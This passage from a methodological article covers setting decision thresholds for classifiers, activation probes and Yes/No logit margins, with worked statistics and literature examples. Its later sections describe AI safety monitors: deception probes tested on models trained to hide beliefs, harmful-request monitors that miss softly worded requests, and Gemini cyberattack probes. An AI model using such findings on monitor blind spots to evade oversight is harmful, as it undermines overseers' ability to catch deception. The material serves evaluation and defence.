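Differences between groups can also hide a good ranking. Suppose two equally large datasets follow the two-normal model, with the negatives' mean at 0 in one and 3 in the other. Each has an AUROC of 0.921 and allows 84% balanced accuracy with its own threshold. When they are pooled, the AUROC is 0.77 and no single threshold gives more than 68% balanced accuracy. The two datasets need different thresholds, which makes the score look mediocre in the pooled figures.

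Pooling groups can completely hide a reversal in one of them. *Truth is Universal* found a direction in the activations with an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. On an even mixture of the two, such a direction can have a pooled AUROC of about 0.5, the same as a direction with no signal.

Arithmetic alone can also produce an extreme AUROC within groups. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* describes a difficulty score that gives each attempt the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. Leaving out a success lowers that rate and leaving out a failure raises it, so every failed attempt at a problem scores above every successful one. The AUROC within problems is therefore exactly 0, even though there is no reversed signal.

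### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues applied most of these checks to Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. They started from 600 logical arguments, made from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas, and showed the model the premises of each with a candidate conclusion. Half of the 1,200 trials used the true conclusion, and the rest used a foil that differed by a single change of meaning, usually from a statement to its negation. The prompt asked whether the conclusion followed and told the model to answer with one word, YES or NO. The model answered YES in every trial, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Reversing the order of the two options changed none of the answers.

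The margin between the YES and NO logits still had an AUROC of 0.887. Every margin was above zero, and the offset was 4.6 standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single threshold on the margin, using 29 of the 30 proof structures and testing on the remaining one, with each structure held out in turn. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. The threshold averaged 2.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for YES, and it hardly varied between rounds. Two normal distributions with equal spread and the same AUROC would allow 80.4%, so the accuracy was about as high as could be expected from the ranking.

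Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well. This requires knowing that half the correct answers are YES, but no labelled examples.

A linear probe on the model's activations ranked the trials better than the margin did, with an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures absent from its training data. Villuri and colleagues use the two AUROCs together to distinguish three explanations for answers at chance level:

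| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that moves the margins |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations with a probe |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

By this test, Qwen3-0.6B is mainly miscalibrated. Only a probe can recover the difference of 0.076 between its two AUROCs, and that difference shrinks to 0.010 in Qwen3-4B and 0.008 in Qwen3-8B. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence comes from artificial tasks in English and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

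It is also clearer that the threshold is wrong than what the model has worked out. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Much of the signal therefore reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds on its own.

A second task ruled out that shortcut. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the candidate answer gives its final position. Every false answer is the true endpoint of another path, so the answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the right diagnosis was an absent signal. On paths of two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests a weak signal that the margin partly misses. The always-YES behaviour therefore had a different main cause here than in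 the logic task, and counting the answers could not have shown the difference.

To see how much of a model's accuracy depends on the offset, Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Some such relation is inevitable, because the answer depends only on the margin and the threshold. The ranking stayed fairly stable, which is more informative. Within each model, AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, correcting the threshold in each configuration reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.107 to 0.022, so most of its apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from changes in the offset.

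Worked examples in the prompt also mostly changed the offset. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and its accuracy rose from 50% to 81.9%, while its AUROC only rose from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered some trials, since the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, well above what a new threshold achieved, so the reasoning probably added information.

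The threshold did not cause some other failures. When the prompt asked for the letter B if the conclusion was supported and A if it wasn't, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell as low as 0.03. The margin ranked the trials almost perfectly in reverse, and a fitted threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

The 8-billion-parameter model failed for a different reason. Its free-form answers were 84.8% accurate, compared with 93.2% for the smaller model, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Applying a fitted threshold to its margin gave 94.2%, but the default threshold of 0 gave 94.3%, so the improvement came entirely from using the margin instead of the text. When written answers score poorly, counting the unusable ones first helps show whether the threshold is at fault.

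### Why a probe's scores are offset

The simplest cause is a missing intercept. A probe that uses w·h alone has its boundary at zero, while the midpoint between the projected class means is

w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2

For a difference-of-means probe, where w = μ₊ − μ₋, the midpoint between the projected class means is (|μ₊|² − |μ₋|²)/2, where |μ| is the length of the vector. Zero is therefore the right boundary only if both class means are equally far from the origin. In the earlier example with μ₊ = (3, 1) and μ₋ = (1, 0), the midpoint is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5, so the zero threshold is off by 4.5. Adding (10, 0) to every activation moves the midpoint to 24.5, but the projected means are still 5 apart and the ranking of the examples doesn't change.

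Real activations often have a large component in common. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) notes that their mean can be far enough from zero that the centres of different clusters all point in nearly the same direction. Only the part of this mean that lies along w shifts the scores. Subtracting the mean activation before applying the probe removes that shift, and *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes such centring as common practice. Centring is harmless when it is done only in the analysis, but removing the common component while the model is running damages the model's predictions.

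An intercept fitted on other data can be just as wrong as a missing one. *Truth is Universal* attributes TTPD's 200 errors about cities to an intercept learned from other topics. Affirmative and negated statements also needed slightly different intercepts. The paper suggests that learning the direction before the intercept, as TTPD does, gives a direction that works on more kinds of data but makes a good intercept harder to find. Logistic regression learns both at once, and when it failed, the direction was more often the cause.

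Standardisation can introduce the same error less visibly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors, subtracts the training mean m from each activation value and divides by the training standard deviation d before applying the weights:

s = Σ w(h − m)/d + b

The sum runs over all the numbers in the activation vector. The terms that contain m are the same for every example, so they act as part of the intercept. If the activations in a new dataset are all shifted by the same vector, every score moves by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, but the threshold is now wrong even though b hasn't changed.

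The base rate in the training data also enters the intercept. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an example is positive are

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(likelihood ratio) + log(π/(1 − π))

Logistic regression estimates the log-odds that an example is positive, which equal the log of the likelihood ratio plus log(π/(1 − π)). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the example's features among positives divided by their probability among negatives, and π is the base rate in the training data. With balanced training data, the second term is zero. With 2.7% positives it is −3.6, so an example's features must be 36 times as probable among positives as among negatives before its predicted probability reaches 0.5. If the same classifier is then used on balanced data, its threshold is too high by 3.6 on the logit scale.

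Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, report what can happen with rare classes. They trained an image classifier to detect 14 findings on chest X-rays and tested it on 12,000 images. At the default threshold of 0.5, it never predicted 11 of the 14 findings, although its AUROC was above chance for all of them. Six of the findings show the pattern:

| Finding | Share of images | AUROC | TPR at 0.5 |
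|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 17.5% | 0.660 | 0.110 |
| Effusion | 12.1% | 0.827 | 0.143 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 10.9% | 0.729 | 0 |
| Pneumothorax | 4.9% | 0.738 | 0.012 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 2.7% | 0.830 | 0 |
| Edema | 1.8% | 0.849 | 0 |

The two findings with the highest AUROCs are among those the classifier never reported. Rarity explains only part of this, because the classifier sometimes reported pneumothorax but never atelectasis, which is twice as common. The spread of the scores also matters, because a classifier that separates the classes weakly seldom assigns a high probability to a rare finding.

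A lack of positive predictions also does not prove that the probabilities are wrong. If no image is more likely than not to show an enlarged heart, never reporting one gives the fewest errors, but it doesn't help a doctor find the patients who have one. By the inequality in the previous section, some threshold would give cardiomegaly a balanced accuracy of at least 0.708 on those images. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy recommend choosing a threshold for each finding on validation data, but they did not test this. They also blame the short training and low-resolution images, so a better-trained classifier might have reported more of the findings even at a threshold of 0.5.

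A calibration score would not have revealed the problem. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always predicting each finding's base rate, without looking at the image, would score 0.0472. The classifier's average of 0.0453 is only slightly better, though it looks excellent on its own.

### Why Yes/No margins are offset

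Language models are often biased toward one answer word, whatever the question. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 open models and found a moderate bias toward No on yes/no questions. To correct it, they average the log-probability of each answer over a small balanced set of questions and subtract that average from the answer's log-probability on new questions. With two answers, this is equivalent to moving the threshold on the margin from 0 to the average margin. On bAbI, a set of simple reading-comprehension questions, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 59.0% to 87.9%. The instruction-tuned version started at 86.6% and gained 2.1 points.

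The preferred word depends on the model. Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B favoured YES, and Hasan and colleagues found strong preferences for Yes in some models and for No in others. Villuri and colleagues measured an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards YES in the version of Qwen3-0.6B released before training on human preferences, so its preference didn't come from that training, though such training could plausibly teach a model to agree with its users. The 4-billion-parameter version from the same stage had almost no offset.

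A nonzero average margin is evidence of such a preference only if you know the base rate. If 80% of the right answers are Yes, an unbiased model should also have a positive average margin. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that the right answers are balanced when it estimates answer preferences from unlabelled recordings. This was reasonable there because its data were nearly balanced.

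The wording of the question can move the offset as well. Hasan and colleagues found accuracy differences of up to 64 percentage points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed negation differently, for instance with "incorrect" instead of "not correct". Their figures cover only accuracy, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the offset and how much from a worse ranking. Bhatt and Ivanova's results point more directly to the offset. When they computed the correction with one prompt format and applied it to another, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about one case in ten. The result was the same when they computed it on one model and applied it to another.

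Even with one model and one prompt template, the offset can depend on the subject of the question. Wienholt and colleagues asked MedGemma-27B whether chest X-rays supported a series of statements, and chose a threshold for each statement on validation images. The table gives the TPR and specificity on test images for three of the statements. "No Finding" means the X-ray is normal, and "Support Devices" covers equipment such as tubes and pacemakers.

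| Statement | TPR / specificity at 0.5 | Validation threshold | The same threshold as a margin | TPR / specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.005 | −5.3 | 0.945 / 0.696 |
| Pleural Effusion | 0.700 / 0.900 | 0.072 | −2.6 | 0.850 / 0.792 |
| Support Devices | 0.994 / 0.108 | 0.899 | +2.2 | 0.740 / 0.819 |

For "No Finding", the AUROC was 0.921, but at the default threshold the model output "no" for every X-ray, which classified them all as abnormal. The new threshold raised balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.82. For "Support Devices", the model made the opposite error and output "yes" for nearly every image. A general bias toward one answer word can't be the only cause, because it would shift all three statements in the same direction by about the same amount.

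Wienholt and colleagues found that the best threshold was below 0.5 for 11 of the 13 findings they examined, and they interpret this as a bias towards negative answers. Their prompt, which was to answer no whenever the image was indeterminate, may have contributed. Even without any bias, rare findings would have low thresholds. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy would equal the base rate, which is below 0.5 for any finding present in fewer than half the images. But rarity can't account for a threshold as low as 0.005 unless only about one X-ray in 200 was normal.

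## Deciding what the threshold should optimise

To search the validation scores for a better threshold, researchers need a criterion, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise. Different criteria give different thresholds on the same scores. The threshold tuner in scikit-learn maximises balanced accuracy unless the user specifies something else, so a user who accepts that setting replaces a default threshold with a default criterion. Researchers should choose the criterion before they search, because trying several and keeping the one with the best result fits both the criterion and the threshold to the validation data.

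The examples below use the two-normal model from earlier, with the negatives' mean at 0, which puts the midpoint at 1. Unless stated otherwise, 10% of the data points are positive.

### Expected cost

The most direct criterion is the harm that the mistakes do. If a false positive costs c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN, and the base rate is π, the average cost per example is

(1 − π) × FPR × c_FP + π × (1 − TPR) × c_FN

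If the classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, no search is necessary. Labelling an example positive when its probability is p costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, and labelling it negative costs p × c_FN. The two are equal at

p = c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold for calibrated probabilities from how bad each kind of mistake is. The usual default of 0.5 is right when both mistakes are equally bad. If missing a positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1.

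People seldom know the relative harms of false positives and false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins et al., 2024) discusses a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated properly. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. Even this wide range is useful because it excludes the default threshold of 50%.

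Costs can also differ from one example to the next. In Elkan's illustration, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was honest. If the bank approves the payment, it earns 2% of the amount from an honest customer and loses the whole amount to a fraudster. These figures imply that the best threshold depends on the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%.

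Many probes and Yes/No margins rank examples well but give poorly calibrated probabilities, so we can't apply the formula for p to them directly. For such classifiers, Elkan advises finding the equivalent threshold empirically, by computing the average cost at each candidate threshold on the validation data and choosing the threshold with the lowest average cost. The π in the cost formula should be the base rate where the classifier will be used, which may differ from the rate in the validation split.

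In the two-normal model, the cheapest threshold has a simple formula. Lowering the threshold slightly catches a few more positives and adds a few more false alarms, and the best place to stop is where the two effects cancel. At a score of t, the positives' density is e^(2(t − 1)) times the negatives', which gives

t = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) × c_FP / (π × c_FN)]

The threshold rises when positives are rarer or when false alarms do more harm relative to misses. Because it depends on the logarithm of that relative harm, misjudging the harm by a factor of two moves the threshold by only 0.35 standard deviations.

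### Accuracy

Accuracy is π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR), where π is the base rate of positives. This equals 1 minus the expected loss when each mistake has a loss of 1. Maximising accuracy makes sense if false positives and false negatives are equally bad and the validation data have the same base rate as the data the probe will be used on.

With 10% positives, the best threshold for accuracy is 1 + ln(9)/2 = 2.10, which missed more than half of the positives in the earlier example. With 1% positives, the best threshold rises to 3.30 and the TPR falls from 46% to 10%. This threshold is still the right one if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. But its accuracy is 99.05%, barely higher than the 99% from always answering No, even though the classifier has an AUROC of 0.921.

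### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

The same threshold maximises balanced accuracy and J, and in the two-normal model it is the midpoint. Neither measure depends on the base rate, so the best threshold stays the same when positives become rarer, as long as the score distribution within each class doesn't change.

It can look as if J avoids the question of costs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that it answers the question implicitly. Comparing J with the expected cost, the two give the same threshold when

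c_FN/c_FP = (1 − π)/π

At a base rate of 25%, maximising J therefore counts one missed positive as heavily as three false alarms. At 10%, the ratio is nine, so the midpoint is the right threshold only if missing a positive is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At 75%, the ratio is one third, so a false alarm counts three times as heavily as a missed positive. Smits finds it hard to believe that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men.

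Van Calster and colleagues say that maximising J is inconsistent with decision theory. Smits objects only to doing it by default. In screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads to nothing worse than a doctor's appointment, a health service may want the heavy weight that maximising J puts on misses. The objection also matters little in an experiment on balanced data that only tests whether a model's activations distinguish two classes, because nobody will act on the decisions. It matters much more for a monitor that interrupts users.

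### The midpoint of the class means

The midpoint rule uses only the two class means, so it is steadier on a small validation split than a search through individual scores. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, the midpoint maximises J and therefore implicitly weights false positives and false negatives the same way J does.

The midpoint between the class means may not maximise balanced accuracy when the classes have unequal spreads. Suppose the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the positives have mean 6 and standard deviation 3. The midpoint of 3 is three standard deviations above the negatives' mean but only one below the positives'. A threshold there avoids nearly all false alarms but misses 16% of the positives, for a balanced accuracy of 92.0%. A threshold of 2 misses 9%, with an FPR of 2.3% and a balanced accuracy of 94.3%. A few extreme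 scores can also shift a class mean, and therefore the midpoint, away from where most of the examples lie.

### F1

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged examples that are truly positive. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear in the formula. This suits a search for a few relevant documents among millions, where the irrelevant documents it doesn't return are of no interest. It is less suitable for tasks where both classes matter.

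*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the maximum F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. In the two-normal model with 10% positives, the maximum F1 is 0.612, so the threshold is a probability of 0.306, or a score of 1.69. With equal classes, the maximum F1 is 0.844, so the threshold is a probability of 0.422, or a score of 0.84, slightly below the midpoint.

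Under this rule, the decision on one example depends on the others in the batch. Lipton and colleagues consider an example with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, maximising F1 means labelling the example positive. In a large batch where every other example has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same example is labelled negative.

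They also prove that if the scores carry no information, calling everything positive maximises expected F1. With a fraction π of positives, that F1 is 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.67 on balanced data and 0.18 with 10% positives. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every logic question, therefore had an F1 of 0.67 at chance accuracy. Its F1 would have been zero with NO as the positive class. So an F1 of 0.67 on balanced data is not evidence that a probe works, and a search for the best F1 can make a useless score look informative by choosing a very low threshold.

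Lipton and colleagues warn of this effect in their case study of tagging medical articles with 26,853 subject terms. If a classifier loses the features that identify a rare term, maximising the average F1 over all terms makes it assign that term to many articles.

### The highest TPR under a cap on FPR

Another option is to fix the largest acceptable false positive rate, α, and catch as many positives as possible within it:

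maximise TPR subject to FPR ≤ α

*A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* calls maximising TPR under a cap on FPR the Neyman–Pearson criterion and notes that it requires no base rate. Lowering the threshold never reduces TPR or FPR, so the solution is the lowest threshold that keeps FPR within the cap. Setting it requires only negative examples, which helps when real positives are scarce, as with attacks or strategic lies. In the two-normal model, a 5% cap puts the threshold at 1.64 and gives a TPR of 64%, while a 1% cap puts it at 2.33 and gives a TPR of 37%.

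A cap suits a team that can review only so many alarms, but it also implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. At a base rate of 10%, the 1% cap is the best choice in this model only if a false alarm is 1.6 times as bad as a miss. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same cap is best if a miss is 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues object similarly to requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which can require very different probability thresholds depending on the base rate.

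The cap also needs a unit, such as each chance to raise an alarm or each task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that if a harmless task gives a monitor ten independent chances to raise an alarm, a 5% false positive rate per chance gives a 40% false positive rate per task. Someone who reviews whole tasks should therefore set the cap per task.

The same paper has a more extreme example of a high AUROC with a low TPR under a tight cap. One activation probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts at a task, nearly the same as the two-normal model's. At its threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The comparison is not exact, because the cap applied to groups of ten attempts and included a safety margin. But the highest-scoring negatives determine the threshold and have little influence on AUROC.

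### The same scores under each criterion

The table shows the results of applying each criterion to 1,000 examples from the two-normal model, 100 of them positive. Each threshold minimises the total harm from errors if one miss is as bad as the number of false alarms in the last column.

| Criterion | Threshold | TPR | FPR | Missed positives | False alarms | Implied cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
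| J, balanced accuracy or midpoint | 1.00 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 16 | 143 | 9 |
| FPR at most 5% | 1.64 | 63.9% | 5.0% | 36 | 45 | 2.5 |
| F1 | 1.69 | 62.2% | 4.6% | 38 | 41 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy | 2.10 | 46.1% | 1.8% | 54 | 16 | 1 |
| FPR at most 1% | 2.33 | 37.2% | 1.0% | 63 | 9 | 0.6 |

Choosing a threshold by the wrong criterion can greatly increase the total loss. The midpoint gives a loss of 159 and the accuracy threshold 70 when the two mistakes are equally bad, but the losses are 286 and about 500 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive. Accuracy is a poor guide to these differences, since it stays between 91.9% and 93.0% in the last four rows while the number of missed positives rises from 36 to 63.

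### Deception probes with a cap on chat data

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, set their threshold for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat data unrelated to deception, and reported a true positive rate of at least 96%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and could match that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all replies. When Cooney and colleagues used the 99th percentile of whole-reply scores instead, the true positive rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore have been higher, so the original one produced more false positives than intended.

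Unrelated chat is a practical choice for the negatives because it is plentiful, needs no labelled lies, and resembles most of what a deployed monitor would see. But the 1% then measures false alarms only on ordinary chat, not how often the probe would flag an honest answer to a question that invites a lie. Most tests of deception probes use such honest answers as their negatives.

Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide a belief or a behaviour and tested several detectors on them. For all but one detector, they set the threshold at a 1% positive rate on chat replies. A probe built like Goldowsky-Dill's had a median AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52. By the earlier inequality, fitting a threshold to each model would have raised the median balanced accuracy to at least 0.64. Another probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied, had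 the same median AUROC and a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Its calibration chats included the same question, which may have given it a better threshold.

The choice of harmless prompts for setting a threshold matters even between two collections of ordinary chat. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set thresholds for seven monitors of harmful requests, including a linear probe, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from the WildChat collection. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

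Karne then looked at 344 harmful requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. The linear probe missed 270 of them with the WildChat threshold and 326 with a threshold set on LMSYS. Relaxing the WildChat cap to 10% reduced the misses to 107.

The TPR also depends on which positives are included. At the 1% WildChat threshold, the linear probe caught 67% of the softly worded requests that the model refused, but only 21% of those it answered. A monitor adds the most protection on requests the model would answer, so averaging the TPR over both groups would overstate the monitor's value.

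### The Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Only ordinary prompts and short attacks had validation splits, so the search in effect minimised

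10 × FPR + (1 − TPR)

The formula weights the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but this doesn't make each false alarm ten times as important as a miss. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 harmless prompts for each attack, so one missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. They published both sets of results. The table shows a linear probe that averages over tokens and an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token. The researchers selected the attention probe for further experiments.

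| Probe | Weight on missed attacks | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.06% | 29.9% | 93.4% |
| Linear | 5 | 1.05% | 13.7% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 1 | 0.21% | 16.7% | 39.4% |
| Attention | 5 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

With the higher weight, each probe missed roughly half as many short attacks but raised more false alarms. Some of the change may come from selecting different probes rather than from moving the threshold, because Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times and kept the run with the lowest weighted validation error.

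The weighted test error of the linear probe rose from 1.63% to 6.18%, but the weights in the error measure had changed, so the rise does not mean that the probe got worse. Kramár and colleagues also tried a metric with hard limits on the false positive rate, but found it confusing because it jumped whenever a result crossed a limit.

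## Setting the threshold on validation data and freezing it

Once you have chosen a criterion, finding the threshold takes little computation. Most of the work is keeping the data for each choice separate, because the test result is a fair estimate only if no earlier choice depended on the test labels. The steps, in order, are to split the data, fit the probe, choose the layer and sign, choose the threshold, record everything, and run the test once.

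### Splitting by source item

Datasets for probes often contain several versions of one item, such as a true statement and its false counterpart, or one question in five phrasings. All versions of an item should go into the same split. Otherwise the probe is trained on some versions of an item, and its scores on the remaining versions are not typical of its scores on new items.

*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) recommends splitting the data by whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. If it will be used on new patients, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units. The number of independent units also determines how precisely a threshold can be estimated from the data.

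An identifier for the source item makes such a split easy. Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, looked inside a vision-language model for signs that a question about an image can't be answered. They built their dataset by altering existing questions and images, and used the original question's identifier to keep its variants in the same split. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), which tests detectors of AI-written posts about disasters, separates its data more strictly. The four versions of each post share an identifier, and the thresholds come from a separate collection of 6,000 texts about other disasters. Place names and hashtags are specific to an event, so a detector could score well on a random split by memorising events.

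Ignoring the grouping doesn't always do harm. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trained probes to detect wrong intermediate answers planted in arithmetic problems, with 1,400 examples made from 500 base problems. Keeping all versions of a problem together when splitting the data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 across the five models. Grouping is still worth doing, because it takes almost no effort and nobody knows beforehand whether it will matter.

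### Choosing the layer and sign, then the threshold

To choose a layer, you can fit a probe at each candidate layer on the training split, score one slice of the validation data with each probe, and keep the layer with the highest AUROC. *LUMOS* (2026), a paper on tracing what language models know, chose its layer this way on a held-out development set.

The same validation slice is also used to set the sign of the scores. If a higher score should mean "more likely positive" but the AUROC is well below 0.5, the training labels may be at fault, so it is best to find the cause before flipping the scores. *cutpointr* (2020), the paper on an R package for choosing thresholds, describes an option to detect the direction automatically. This is convenient on validation data, but on test data it would make a reversed score look like a good one.

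It is then better to choose the threshold on a second slice of the validation data. The layer that performs best out of 32 on the first slice usually does so partly by chance, so its scores separate the classes slightly better there than they will elsewhere. The effect on a single threshold is normally small, so if labels are scarce, one slice can serve for both choices, as long as it contains no test data. Kim and colleagues used a single validation split of 1,000 examples to select their probes and set the threshold, which they then applied unchanged to 2,000 test examples.

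Some tasks don't need a threshold. On multiple-choice questions, *LUMOS* scores each of the four options and picks the one with the highest score, so an offset common to all four has no effect.

### Candidates, ties and equal scores

Any two thresholds between the same pair of adjacent scores give the same decisions on the validation data, so it is enough to try one threshold per gap, plus one below the lowest score and one above the highest. Ten distinct scores give eleven candidates. The usual choice within a gap is the midpoint, which is as far as possible from the scores on either side. In the earlier example with ten margins, every threshold between 3.0 and 3.2 gave 90% accuracy. A threshold of 3.01 would misclassify a new negative at 3.05, but the midpoint, 3.1, would classify it correctly.

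*cutpointr* compares several R packages and finds that the others don't let the user choose whether to use midpoints. scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* tries 100 thresholds by default instead of one per gap between scores.

Two candidates can also tie for the best result. In the ten-margin example, 3.1 and 3.75 both give 90%. A program that keeps the first maximum it finds returns 3.1 if it works upwards and 3.75 if it works downwards. Their average, 3.425, gives only 80% because it misclassifies both the positive at 3.2 and the negative at 3.6. The rule for breaking ties should be fixed before looking at the results. Two sensible options are to take the candidate with fewer false positives or the one nearer the midpoint of the class means. Here the midpoint is 3.45, and both rules select 3.75.

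A score exactly equal to the threshold needs a rule too. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* counts it as positive, while *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* raises an alarm only if the score is strictly higher. The difference seldom matters for finely graded scores, but model outputs can be coarse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format many language models use, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The margin between two logits in that range is therefore a multiple of 0.125, and many examples share the same score.

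*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports an error in this detail for one benchmark. The threshold file, written before the test, specified "at least" where the statistical guarantee needed "strictly above". An audit before submission corrected the comparison. No test score equalled a threshold, so the correction changed no decisions.

### An early example

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, the paper that popularised truth probes, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) found that their threshold was misplaced and used held-out data to correct it. Their classifier, SAPLMA, is a small neural network that uses a language model's activations to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They trained it on 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on 245 statements that the language model OPT-6.7b had generated,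 48.6% of which were true.

With activations from layer 28, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 63.6% at the default threshold of 0.5, where it classified about 70% of the statements as true. Azaria and Mitchell therefore used 30% of the generated statements only to choose a threshold and tested on the remaining 70%. The threshold averaged 0.88, and accuracy rose to 71.3%. That is close to the roughly 69% that two normal distributions with equal spread and the same AUROC would allow.

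Fitting a threshold helped little when the AUROC was low. A comparison classifier that read text embeddings from the older model BERT had an AUROC of 0.60, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy from 51% to only 57%. Azaria and Mitchell also tried asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The model leaned towards "true", so they divided its probability for "true" by its probability for "false" and used the average ratio as the threshold. Accuracy was still about 50% because the AUROC was only 0.48.

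With about 170 test statements, the accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The threshold also came from the same kind of statements as the test set, so the experiment shows that a few dozen labelled examples can correct an offset on new material. It does not show that a threshold learned on the original six topics would have worked.

### Freezing the threshold and running the test

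Before scoring any test example, record everything that could move the scores relative to the threshold:

- the threshold to full precision, whether it applies to a margin or a probability, and what happens to a score equal to it
- the probe's weights, intercept and sign, and the layer and token position it reads
- the full prompt, including any system prompt, and the exact answer tokens
- the means and standard deviations used to centre or standardise the activations
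- the model version and its numerical precision
- the items in each split, and the rule for examples that yield no usable score

An error in any of these can shift every score by the same amount without changing the AUROC, even though most of them seem routine.

A dated file recording the threshold is enough for most purposes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* goes further and stores a hash of the model, the features and the thresholds. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so anyone can check later that the threshold is the one fixed before the test. The paper's procedure also keeps failed runs in the record instead of repeating them until they succeed.

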